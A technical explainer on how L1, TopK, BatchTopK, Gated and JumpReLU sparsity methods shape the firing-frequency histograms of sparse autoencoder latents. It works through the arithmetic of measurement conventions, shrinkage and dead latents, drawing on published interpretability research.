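# How L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU shape the firing frequencies of sparse autoencoder latents

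## What is a latent frequency histogram, and what does the sparsity setting fix about it?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation, which later layers use in their computations. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single entry rarely has a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's study of a very small language model, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction spread over many neurons.

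A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for undoing this mixing. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, and its training task is to output the same activation that it received. For an activation x, it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The hidden units are the SAE's latents, and their number M is its width. The encoder computes one number per latent, the pre-activation, and the activation function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. A latent fires on a token if its value after σ is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The output x̂ is the sum of the firing latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a constant bias. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂.

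M is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. With so many directions available, there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum, and reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. A sparsity requirement favors the sums that use few latents. Bricken and colleagues compare the task to compressed sensing, where one can recover a long list of numbers from a short summary only because most of the numbers are zero. Sparsity also fits the guess that most concepts are absent from most text (few sentences contain a DNA sequence), and it keeps the result readable, since a person can look through a few dozen firing latents but not fifty thousand. However, for a given training method and width, a sparser SAE typically reconstructs activations less accurately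 (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*).

A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires, and a latent frequency histogram plots the distribution of these frequencies over all the latents in an SAE. The histogram shows how the firings are spread over the latents. L0, the usual summary of sparsity, doesn't show this because it is only the mean number of latents that fire on a token. The histogram was first used as a check on training. *Llama Scope* (2024), a release of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, uses it to catch problems early, on the view that latents which fire very often are probably uninterpretable and that many silent latents may mean the sparsity constraint is too strict. Bricken and colleagues hypothesised that language models contain features with a wide range of frequencies. If they are right, the histogram looks like a measurement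 of the model, but how far that reading can be trusted depends first on how much of the histogram's shape is determined by the sparsity setting.

### Rows, columns and one identity

We can record the firings in a table with one row per token and one column per latent. A cell holds 1 if the latent fired on the token and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with four tokens and five latents.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Active count |
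|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Frequency** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | |

Adding along a row gives the token's active count. Adding down a column and dividing by the number of tokens gives the latent's firing frequency. The mean active count is 8/4 = 2, and the five frequencies also add up to 2. This always happens, because both calculations count the same ones and divide by the same number of tokens. Write a(t,i) for the cell of token t and latent i, T for the number of tokens and p(i) for the frequency of latent i. Then

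Σᵢ p(i) = Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ a(t,i) = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ a(t,i) = L0

and dividing by the number of latents gives

mean frequency = L0 / M.

Choosing the width and the L0 therefore also sets the mean of the histogram, before the SAE has seen any text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) measures an average activation fraction of 32/4096, or about 0.0078, for an SAE that has 4,096 latents and keeps 32 of them per token. The paper presents this as confirmation that the sparsity constraint works. That is fair as a test of the code, but any SAE with those two settings would give the same number whatever it had learned. The identity also explains why wider SAEs in Llama Scope have histograms further to the left. The active count there is 50 at every width, so an SAE with four times as many latents must have a quarter of the mean frequency.

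The identity is useful for testing code. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that their original script counted firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which made every frequency about 6.5% too high. Their SAEs allow at most 64 firings per token, but with this error the frequencies could add up to about 68, so checking the sum can expose the mistake.

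With artificial data, L0 can be calculated from the firing frequencies. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark in which the true features are known, starts from a distribution of firing probabilities ranging from 0.4 down to 0.0005, which gives an L0 of 34. For a real language model, the true probabilities are unknown, so the researcher picks the L0 and the latents' firing frequencies have to add up to it.

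### Two histograms with the same L0

Fixing the mean firing frequency only weakly constrains the histogram. An SAE with M = 131,072 latents and L0 = 100 has a mean frequency of 100/131,072, or about 0.00076. One histogram with this mean is a single spike, where every latent fires about once in 1,300 tokens.

If 78 latents each fire on half of all tokens and L0 stays at 100, those latents contribute 39 firings to the average token. The other 130,994 contribute the remaining 61, so their mean firing frequency is about 0.00047. On the plot, the main body moves slightly to the left and a tiny bump appears at 0.5. The latents in that bump make up 0.06% of the total but produce 39% of all firings. Because a histogram counts each latent once, however often it fires, it is easy to overlook how much of each reconstruction comes from the latents at its right-hand edge.

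The number 78 is roughly realistic. In SAEs of this width, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, which is at most 78 latents. (The frequency of one half is only for the example.)

Which of these histograms appears depends partly on what the sparsity mechanism acts on, and the table makes the differences easy to state:

- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token, so it fixes every row sum at k.
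- BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens, so it fixes the total for the batch and lets the row sums vary.
- An L1 penalty adds a cost proportional to the latents' values, so it prices the total number of firings only indirectly, and it also makes the surviving values too small (shrinkage).
- An L0 penalty, the usual partner of the JumpReLU activation function, charges the same price for every 1 in the table.
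- A frequency penalty prices the column sums, so that a firing costs more on a latent that already fires often.

Only the frequency penalty is computed over columns. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in a set of Google DeepMind research notes that the L0 penalty, averaged over a batch, is exactly proportional to the mean of the frequency histogram, so the spread does not affect it. They add that a very similar argument applies to TopK. Both histograms above are compatible with exactly 100 firings on every token, so a TopK SAE with k = 100 could produce either. Which one it produces depends on the reconstruction error, and so on the activations and the course of training.

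### Conventions that move a histogram

Before anyone compares two published histograms, there is a duller problem, which is that they may not measure the same thing.

The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, because a linear axis would hide the differences between low frequencies. Bricken and colleagues, for example, show a histogram with one peak near 10⁻⁷ and another near 10⁻⁵, and on a linear axis both would appear to be at zero. An SAE's width and L0 fix the arithmetic mean of its latents' firing frequencies, but that mean can be far from the peak on a log axis. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that the logarithm of frequency is roughly bell-shaped in their TopK SAEs. If the standard deviation of such a bell is half a power of ten, the mean is about twice the median, and if it is a full power of ten, the mean is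 about 14 times the median. Two SAEs with the same width and L0 but these different spreads could therefore have peaks a factor of seven apart. A log axis also has no place for latents that never fired, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, so whoever draws the plot must either drop them or put them in a bin of their own.

A latent's frequency also depends on which tokens researchers count. Text often reaches a model with special tokens added to mark its start, end or padding, and the start token can have a far larger activation than any ordinary word. Delisle and Tan found that in three of their models, when a token has such a massive activation, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active latents help to rebuild one dominant direction. In Llama-3.1, they counted 62 such latents that fire almost exclusively at the start position. A latent that fires on every start token and nowhere else has a frequency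 of about 0.008 in texts of 128 tokens, the maximum length in their experiments, and about 0.001 in texts of 1,024 tokens. If researchers leave start tokens out of the count, its frequency is zero and it looks dead. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave special tokens out, as do McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope 2*, a later release of SAEs from Google.

Text length matters for other latents too. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens. In their SAEs for the small model GPT-2, the two densest latents fire increasingly often towards the end of a passage or towards its beginning. The frequency of such latents depends partly on where the researcher cut the text.

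The subject of the text can matter much more. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. On a corpus with no Arabic, the latent would lose about four fifths of its firings. On a purely Arabic corpus, if it responded to Arabic at the same rate as before, its frequency would rise by a factor of 0.81/0.0013, or about 620. The SAE and the model would be the same in both cases. This problem can also arise within a single paper. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) takes the frequencies for one family of SAEs from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, but computes those for its own TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of the web corpus C4, so small differences between the two sets could come from the text.

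Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, though Llama Scope calls such features "ultra-active". Rajamanoharan and colleagues also report results for a 1% threshold, at which their comparison between methods comes out differently. Researchers don't agree on when to call a latent dead. Llama Scope counts a latent as inactive after 100,000 tokens without firing, the text-to-speech paper uses a million, and Gao and colleagues use ten million.

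### Noise at the rare end

These cutoffs matter because a rare latent may, by chance, never fire in a sample. If a latent fires with probability p on each token, independently, the chance that it never fires in a sample of T tokens is (1 − p)ᵀ, which is very close to e^(−pT) when p is small. A latent that fires on average once per ten million tokens has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of never firing in a ten-million-token sample, and about the same probability of firing exactly once. In the remaining 26% of cases, it fires at least twice, so its measured frequency is at least double the true one.

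The same formula shows how much the definition of "dead" can decide. Take a latent whose true frequency is one in a million:

| Source of the cutoff | Silent tokens required | Chance that this latent counts as dead |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope* | 100,000 | 90% |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | 1 million | 37% |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | under 0.01% |

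So the share of dead latents means little without the number of tokens used to measure it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set their threshold for dead latents at a frequency of one in ten million and collected their statistics on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about ten million tokens. In a sample that size, about one firing separates a dead latent from a live one.

The noise matters mainly at the left edge of the histogram. The relative error of a measured frequency is about 1/√(pT). A typical latent from the worked example, with a frequency of 0.00047, would fire about 4,800 times in the same sample, so its measured frequency would be accurate to about 1.5%. At the left edge, the lowest frequency that can appear is 1/T, followed by 2/T and 3/T. On a log axis with narrow bins, these values show up as separate spikes that reflect only the sample size.

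All of this assumes that firings are independent, which is probably too optimistic, because words on one subject tend to cluster. Suppose a latent responds to a topic that appears in one sequence out of 10,000, and fires 100 times in each such sequence. If sequences are 1,000 tokens long, its frequency is about one in 100,000, so a sample of ten million tokens would contain 100 firings on average. But that sample is only 10,000 sequences, and there is a 37% chance that none of them covers the topic and the latent never fires.

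## How does an L1 penalty decide which latents fire, and what does shrinkage do to their frequencies?

The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A latent therefore fires whenever its pre-activation is positive. Training minimises the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, whose coefficient λ the researcher chooses.

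The L1 penalty is on the sum of the latents' values, not the number of latents that fire. Penalising the number would be more natural, but it stays constant under almost any small change to the SAE's weights, so it gives no useful gradient for training. The sum does, and minimising it produces values that are exactly zero.

### The penalty as a threshold

Take an SAE with a single latent, whose decoder direction d has length one, and ignore the biases. Let z be the projection of the activation onto that direction, z = d·x. If the latent has the value f, the loss is

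‖x − f d‖² + λf = ‖x‖² − 2zf + f² + λf

Its slope in f is −2z + 2f + λ, which is zero at f = z − λ/2. Since f can't be negative, the best value is

f = max(0, z − λ/2)

With z = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best value of f is 0.8. The error is then 0.04 and the penalty 0.32, for a total of 0.36. Perfect reconstruction, with f = 1, would give a total of 0.4. If z is 0.15, the latent doesn't fire, because the projection is below 0.2. A ReLU SAE can implement this rule exactly, with d as its encoder row and an encoder bias of −0.2.

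So λ/2 is both the threshold a projection must exceed for the latent to fire and the amount the penalty subtracts from every projection above it, which is called shrinkage. Because this amount is constant, weak activations lose the largest share. If λ/2 is 0.2, a projection of 1 loses 20% and a projection of 0.4 loses half.

Shrinkage alone can't change a latent's frequency, since a value that is too small but still positive counts as a firing, but the threshold can change it. Suppose λ = 0.4, which puts the threshold at 0.2. If a concept's strength, when present, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the latent misses the weakest fifth of the occurrences. If the strength is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the latent misses half of them, and if the strength never exceeds 0.2, the latent never fires for that concept, however common it is.

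Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked through a similar example, with a feature that is present with probability p. The probability multiplies both the error and the penalty, so it cancels, and the predicted shrinkage is the same for rare and common features. They compared this with SAEs for a small model, Pythia-70m, by removing the penalty after training and letting each latent's scale and decoder direction readjust. As predicted, weak latents grew by the largest factors. But frequent latents also grew more than rare ones, which the one-latent example can't explain. The correlation between the growth factor and the logarithm of frequency was 0.79, or 0.65 after controlling for strength. So in practice, the penalty seems to most strongly shrink latents that fire often but weakly.

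### One bias, two jobs

In a real SAE, a latent's projection is rarely zero when its concept is absent. Directions overlap, so other concepts contribute to the projection, and the encoder computes all pre-activations in one step, so it can't first subtract what other latents explain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the resulting dilemma in their JumpReLU paper. If the encoder bias is near zero, the ReLU lets through many small positive pre-activations, and the latent fires on tokens that don't contain the concept, which raises its measured frequency. A lower bias removes these false positives but also reduces every true activation, because a ReLU's output rises from zero at its firing threshold.

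Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, quantify this with a toy model. When the concept is absent, the projection is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is present, the projection has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Their concept is present on half of all tokens, which they admit is unrealistic, so the table also covers a concept present on 1% of tokens.

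| Projection needed to fire | Measured frequency, true frequency 50% | Measured frequency, true frequency 1% | Mean value when the concept is present (ideal: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 57% | 16.7% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 26% | 2.8% | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 1, the rare concept's latent fires almost 17 times as often as the concept appears, and about 94% of its firings are false. At a threshold of 2, its frequency is closer to the concept's true frequency, but the latent misses half of the tokens that contain the concept and loses nine tenths of its value on average. Doubling the output at a threshold of 1 would restore the average value but distort individual values, since a projection of 1.5 would become 1 and a projection of 2.5 would become 3.

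The noise in this model is exaggerated, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues did not test the model against real activations. The effect on rare concepts should still be general, because a rare concept is absent from far more tokens, and noise can trigger its latent on any of them. If noise alone makes a latent fire on a fraction q of tokens, its measured frequency can't be much below q, however rare the concept is. False positives would therefore move rare latents much further to the right on a log axis than common ones.

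The L1 penalty does little to stop this because it is proportional to the size of the activation. A firing of 0.01 adds a hundredth as much to the penalty as a firing of 1, while an L0 penalty would count both equally. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that ReLU SAEs tend to have many of these weak firings, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction. They acknowledge that pruning them after training might close part of the gap between ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs.

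So the L1 histogram contains two opposite errors. Latents fire too rarely when their concepts are present but weak, and too often when their projections are noisy. A single λ controls both errors, and a researcher can't tell from the histogram alone which one dominates for a given latent.

### How large is the shrinkage?

In five of the six layers that Wright and Sharkey studied, the reconstructions were on average only 84–89% as long as the original activations. Some of this shortfall is not shrinkage, because even an unbiased SAE produces reconstructions that are somewhat too short if it is imperfect, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain. They therefore measure γ, the number by which every reconstruction should be divided to minimize the error. A value of 1 means no bias, and a lower value means shrinkage. For ReLU SAEs on the attention outputs of three layers of Gemma-7B, γ ranged from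 0.72 to 0.90, so stretching the reconstructions by about 12–40% would have minimized the error.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a more direct test. It keeps the decoder directions and the set of latents that fire on each token fixed, then searches for the latent values that minimise the reconstruction error. For an L1 SAE, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, refitting also reduced the error but left the mean value unchanged.

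The rise in the mean value is good evidence of shrinkage. The 91% is harder to interpret, because refitting every value on every token also corrects mistakes that the encoder would make even without a penalty. When Wright and Sharkey gave each latent one fixed correction factor and left the directions otherwise unchanged, the squared error fell by only about 6%.

### Why the decoder's length matters

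The derivation above assumed a decoder direction of length one. Without a constraint like this, the SAE could avoid the penalty. Halving all the latents' values and doubling the decoder columns halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the firings unchanged. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

If a latent's decoder column has length n, a value of f contributes nf to the reconstruction but adds only λf to the penalty, so the smallest projection that makes the latent fire is λ/(2n). With λ = 0.4, increasing the column's length from 1 to 10 lowers this threshold from 0.2 to 0.02, so the latent would fire on many more tokens. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every column's length at 1.

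The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, describes another solution, which is to multiply each latent's value by the length of its column inside the penalty:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Lengthening a decoder column no longer reduces the penalty, and the threshold is again λ/2 at any length. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty because rescaling the encoder and decoder against each other no longer changes it. Anthropic's researchers believed it was their most important change since their 2023 study, but they still listed shrinkage as a problem to solve, which makes sense because the new penalty subtracts the same λ/2 from each latent's contribution.

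Neither version of the penalty holds L0 at a set value. In the April notes, SAEs with 131,072 latents and the same λ of 5 had an L0 of about 39, 70 or 33, depending on which small model, and which part of it, they reconstructed. Anthropic also mentions cases in which halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. The mean firing frequency, which is L0 divided by the number of latents, therefore rose by 40%. Two SAEs with almost the same loss can thus have considerably different frequency histograms.

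### How L1 can kill a rare latent

Each time a latent fires during training, the gradient pushes its value f up or down. The slope of the loss with respect to f is 2f − 2r + λ, where r is the part of the input that the other latents leave unexplained, projected onto the latent's decoder direction. If the direction is useful on that token, r is large and training raises the value. If it isn't, r is near zero, so both the error and the penalty push the value down, and the latent becomes less likely to fire next time. On tokens where the latent doesn't fire, the ReLU is flat, so the latent gets no gradient that could raise its value again.

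This is especially dangerous for a latent that could learn a rare concept. Suppose the concept appears on one token in 100,000, but noise triggers the latent on one token in 1,000. The latent then gets about a hundred updates that discourage it from firing for every useful one. A strong, useful firing can outweigh many weak ones, so the latent may survive, but survival becomes less likely as the concept gets rarer.

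The process also slows over time, because a latent's weights change only when it fires. With the 8,192-token batches that Bricken and colleagues used, a latent with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ fires about once every 1,200 training steps. This may explain why their histogram peaks near that frequency, which they suspected was an artifact of training. They found that longer training killed more of these latents, so the peak's position probably depends partly on when training stopped.

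The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* supports this account with evidence from the weights. Nearly all the encoder weight of the ultra-rare latents was on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the encoder first subtracts a fixed bias from its input, those neurons give it a nearly constant signal. With weights of the right sign, that signal acts as an extra negative bias, which helps keep the latents from firing. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the L1 penalty was making latents die before they learned a useful direction.

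Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling, which means periodically resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. The April 2024 recipe also uses an L1 penalty, but it left fewer than 1% of latents dead at the end of training without any resampling. It raises λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which probably gives latents time to learn a direction before the full penalty applies.

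### Three attempts to keep the signal without the bias

In early 2024, researchers tried several ways to remove shrinkage while keeping L1's pressure towards sparsity. In the simplest, Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with the penalty, then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder and one scale factor per latent without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by about 9%. It also undid 24% of the damage to the language model's predictions caused by replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions. L0 did not change, because with a frozen encoder the same latents fire on the same tokens. When they fine-tuned the encoder too, far more latents fired. Fine-tuning with a frozen encoder therefore corrects the activation values but keeps any errors L1 has made in the firing frequencies.

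Anthropic's researchers instead changed the shape of the penalty. In the February notes, they replaced each latent's cost λf with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

For small values, this penalty rises with slope A, like an L1 penalty with λ = A. For large values, it levels off at A/B, so it does almost nothing to shrink strong activations. The resulting SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret, and the researchers traced this to the firing frequencies. These SAEs had many more high-frequency latents than SAEs trained with L1, and the most frequent ones fired on more than 10% of tokens.

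Varying A and B over a wide range didn't help, nor did several small changes to the architecture. One theory in the notes is that L1 works partly because it penalises strong firings. In the simplest version of that theory, only the total pressure towards lower values matters, so a large enough tanh penalty should eliminate the high-frequency latents, but it didn't. Anthropic had no firm explanation and set the approach aside. Shrinkage and the absence of high-frequency latents may be linked, since removing shrinkage this way also caused high-frequency latents to appear.

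The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced in April 2024, splits the encoder's two jobs between two paths:

f(x) = 1[π_gate(x) > 0] · ReLU(π_mag(x))

The gate π_gate decides whether a latent fires, and the magnitude path π_mag decides how strongly. To save parameters, the two paths share the same encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias. The gate's output is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful slope. The loss therefore works on the gate's positive pre-activations:

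L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(π_gate,ᵢ(x)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖²

The last term trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the activation too, using a frozen copy of the decoder. Without it, only the penalty would influence the gate, and the penalty would be lowest if the gate were permanently closed.

In the one-latent case, the last two terms reduce to the ordinary L1 problem. The gate still opens when z exceeds λ/2, but the magnitude path is not penalized and can return the full z. With z = 1 and λ = 0.4, the latent's value is 1 instead of 0.8. For a fixed direction, gating therefore removes the shrinkage without changing the frequency. The penalty for opening the gate still grows with the strength of the signal, unlike the tanh penalty. That may be part of the reason Gated SAEs have few very dense latents, although nobody has isolated this cause.

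On the same Gemma-7B attention outputs, γ for Gated SAEs was between 0.99 and 1.04. Across the models tested, Gated SAEs needed about half as many firings as ReLU SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. But correcting shrinkage explains little of this gain. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a learned scale and shift to a ReLU SAE with frozen directions, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. L1 had apparently also made the SAE learn worse directions. This can alter the histogram too, because a latent's direction affects which tokens it fires on.

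### What replaced the L1 penalty

By mid-2024, two methods without an L1 term had matched or outperformed these repairs. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which sets the number of firings directly, and argued that it also helps by forcing small activations to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then combined JumpReLU with an L0 penalty. On Gemma 2 9B, its reconstructions were consistently better than those of Gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as good as those of TopK.

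*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds on gating to examine whether opposite concepts need separate latents. Delisle and Tan used the L1 penalty for a different purpose, adding it to TopK SAEs to make the important latents more reproducible between training runs.

Delisle and Tan's reasoning depends on the same unit-length rule as before. Suppose an SAE has to rebuild the dominant direction of a massive activation. One latent aligned with that direction can do it with a value of 1. Latents that each have an alignment of only 0.25 need values that add up to 4, which makes the L1 penalty four times as large. TopK alone doesn't favor either solution. In GPT-2, weakly aligned latents made up 93.6% of the 50 most important latents without the penalty, and 73% with the strongest penalty they tried.

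## What changes when the active count is fixed for every token, or only on average?

With an L1 penalty, L0 is an indirect result of the chosen λ. TopK turns it into a setting. Gao and colleagues adapted the method from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, and it works as follows on each token:

1. The encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent.
2. TopK ranks these numbers from largest to smallest.
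3. It leaves the k largest unchanged and sets all the others to zero.

The decoder is the same as before. The training loss is just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², so no penalty shrinks the values that are kept.

In a TopK SAE, k is an upper limit on the number of active latents per token, because a ReLU after the ranking sets any negative pre-activations among the top k to zero. Gao and colleagues found that this almost never happens for reasonable values of k, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that it becomes frequent as k grows. The SAE's L0 can therefore be lower than its nominal k, and its mean firing frequency lower than k/M.

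### A new threshold on every token

Gao and colleagues note that a TopK SAE without an encoder bias is equivalent to one whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly k latents always exceed it. The invented pre-activations below, for three tokens and four latents, show how this affects firing frequencies.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
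| Token 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

With k = 2, latent 3 fires on token 1, where its pre-activation is only 0.3, and on token 2, where it is 0.5. It doesn't fire on token 3, where it is 0.7, because three other latents are stronger there. The threshold is between 0.2 and 0.3 on token 1, but between 0.8 and 1.1 on token 3. Latent 3 therefore has a firing frequency of two thirds, but doesn't fire on the token where its pre-activation is highest.

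A latent's frequency under TopK therefore depends on the strength of the other latents as well as its own. A weak latent can fire on an easy token, where few other latents are strong, but be excluded by stronger ones on a hard token. The two densest latents in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs track position in the passage and fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens. The researchers suspect that both would fire more often if TopK didn't cut off their lower values. If so, the 40% partly reflects the choice of k. Every token has a position, so a latent that tracks position could fire on far more than 40% of them.

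Huang and colleagues studied the cutoff more systematically, using paraphrases. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that, if it fires on a text, it also fires on a paraphrase of that text. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, and looked at latents with frequencies between 0.5% and 5%:

| k | Mean sensitivity | Examples where the kth and next pre-activations differ by less than 0.01 |
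|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Width made almost no difference. A larger k moves the cutoff further down the ranking, where the pre-activations are apparently closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. One latent in 128th place, 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to 155th when the sentence was reworded and stopped firing. In the SAE with the largest width and k, 94.1% of the firings nearest the cutoff disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

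These results don't show that TopK lowers the frequencies of such latents, because sensitivity counts only the firings that a paraphrase removes, and rewording may push other latents above the cutoff just as often. Some latents may also respond to the wording itself, in which case they should stop firing when it changes. But the results suggest that for latents near the cutoff, which tokens count toward a measured frequency is partly accidental. Huang and colleagues call these latents rare, but they are not at the left edge of the histogram. With 12,288 latents and k = 128, the mean frequency is about 1%, well inside their "rare" range.

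### AuxK and the left edge of the histogram

TopK can also produce dead latents. A latent outside the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and may stay outside permanently. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

Their main remedy is an extra loss called AuxK. During training, they flag a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for ten million tokens. On each token, they first compute the error that the normal reconstruction leaves, e = x − x̂. They then rank only the dead latents, keep a fixed number of them (typically 512), and use the decoder to turn their values into an estimate of the error, ê. The full loss is

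L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is small, typically 1/32. The dead latents still contribute nothing to x̂, but they now have a gradient, which turns them towards whatever the live latents fail to explain. If this makes a latent useful enough, it eventually enters the top k on some token. It then counts as alive again and trains in the normal way.

AuxK, combined with initializing each latent's encoder and decoder directions to match, kept dead latents down to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents and removed almost all of them in smaller SAEs.

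Bricken and colleagues found two peaks in their L1 histogram, one of them near 10⁻⁷. Gao and colleagues found only one in their TopK histogram, but they point out that their training procedure treats 10⁻⁷ as a rough minimum frequency. AuxK keeps pushing any latent that fires less than once in ten million tokens back into use. The missing second peak is therefore weak evidence that the language model has no extremely rare concepts, because AuxK would probably have emptied that region anyway.

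AuxK doesn't help a latent that fires once every five million tokens, because that latent never counts as dead. Ayonrinde (2024) calls such latents "dying" in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. When Ayonrinde ranked the latents in Gao and colleagues' published SAEs by frequency, most closely followed a Zipf curve, in which frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, but the rarest fired less often than the curve predicted. Ayonrinde attributes this to a vicious circle in which rarely used latents get few updates and so remain poorly trained. That may be right, but a bell-shaped distribution of log frequencies, which is how Gao and colleagues describe their SAEs, would also fall below a Zipf curve at the rare end, so the shortfall alone doesn't show that anything went wrong in training.

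AuxK isn't essential to TopK, either. *Llama Scope* uses no auxiliary loss and reports that dead latents are rarely a problem. It starts training with k set to 4,096, the dimension of the activation, and lowers it to its final value over the first 10% of steps.

### One budget for a whole batch

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that using the same k for every token was "likely suboptimal", and that it would be better to fix only the average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across the whole batch. Training is otherwise the same as for TopK, including AuxK.

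In the example above, n × k is 6, and the six largest pre-activations are 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Four of them are on token 3.

| | Active counts of tokens 1, 2, 3 | Frequencies of latents 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33 |
| BatchTopK | 1, 1, 4 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The frequencies add up to 2 in both rows, as they must, but latent 1 now fires on every token. Latent 3 fires only on token 3, where its pre-activation is highest. A single threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 applies to the whole batch.

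This should help reconstruction. If the decoder directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, a latent with the value f reduces the squared error by f². TopK's six firings then reduce the error by 4.80, and BatchTopK's by 5.59, the most that any six firings could achieve with these idealized directions. Real decoder directions overlap, so the largest values aren't always the most useful. Ayonrinde developed a nearly identical method, Mutual Choice, at about the same time. He calls the assumption that larger values matter more the Monotonic Importance Heuristic, and warns that some weak firings may be critically important.

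### How much does the flexible count help?

Bussmann and colleagues plotted the active counts for one of their BatchTopK SAEs. Some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. They trained SAEs with k, the average active count, set to 16, 32 and 64, but don't specify which one the plot shows, so 80 could be anywhere from 1.25 to 5 times the average.

The plot has a separate peak at the low end, which comes from the special token at the beginning of each sequence. This makes sense because, as Ayonrinde points out, that token is very common and its activation is the same every time, so it should be easy to reconstruct. Bussmann and colleagues note that a TopK SAE would still use as many latents on it as on any other token.

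However, using fewer latents on the start token frees too few firings to matter much. If k = 32 and the start token needs only one latent, that frees 31 firings per sequence. The training sequences had up to 128 tokens, so in a full one, each of the other 127 tokens would gain about a quarter of a firing on average. Most of any benefit must therefore come from moving firings between ordinary tokens.

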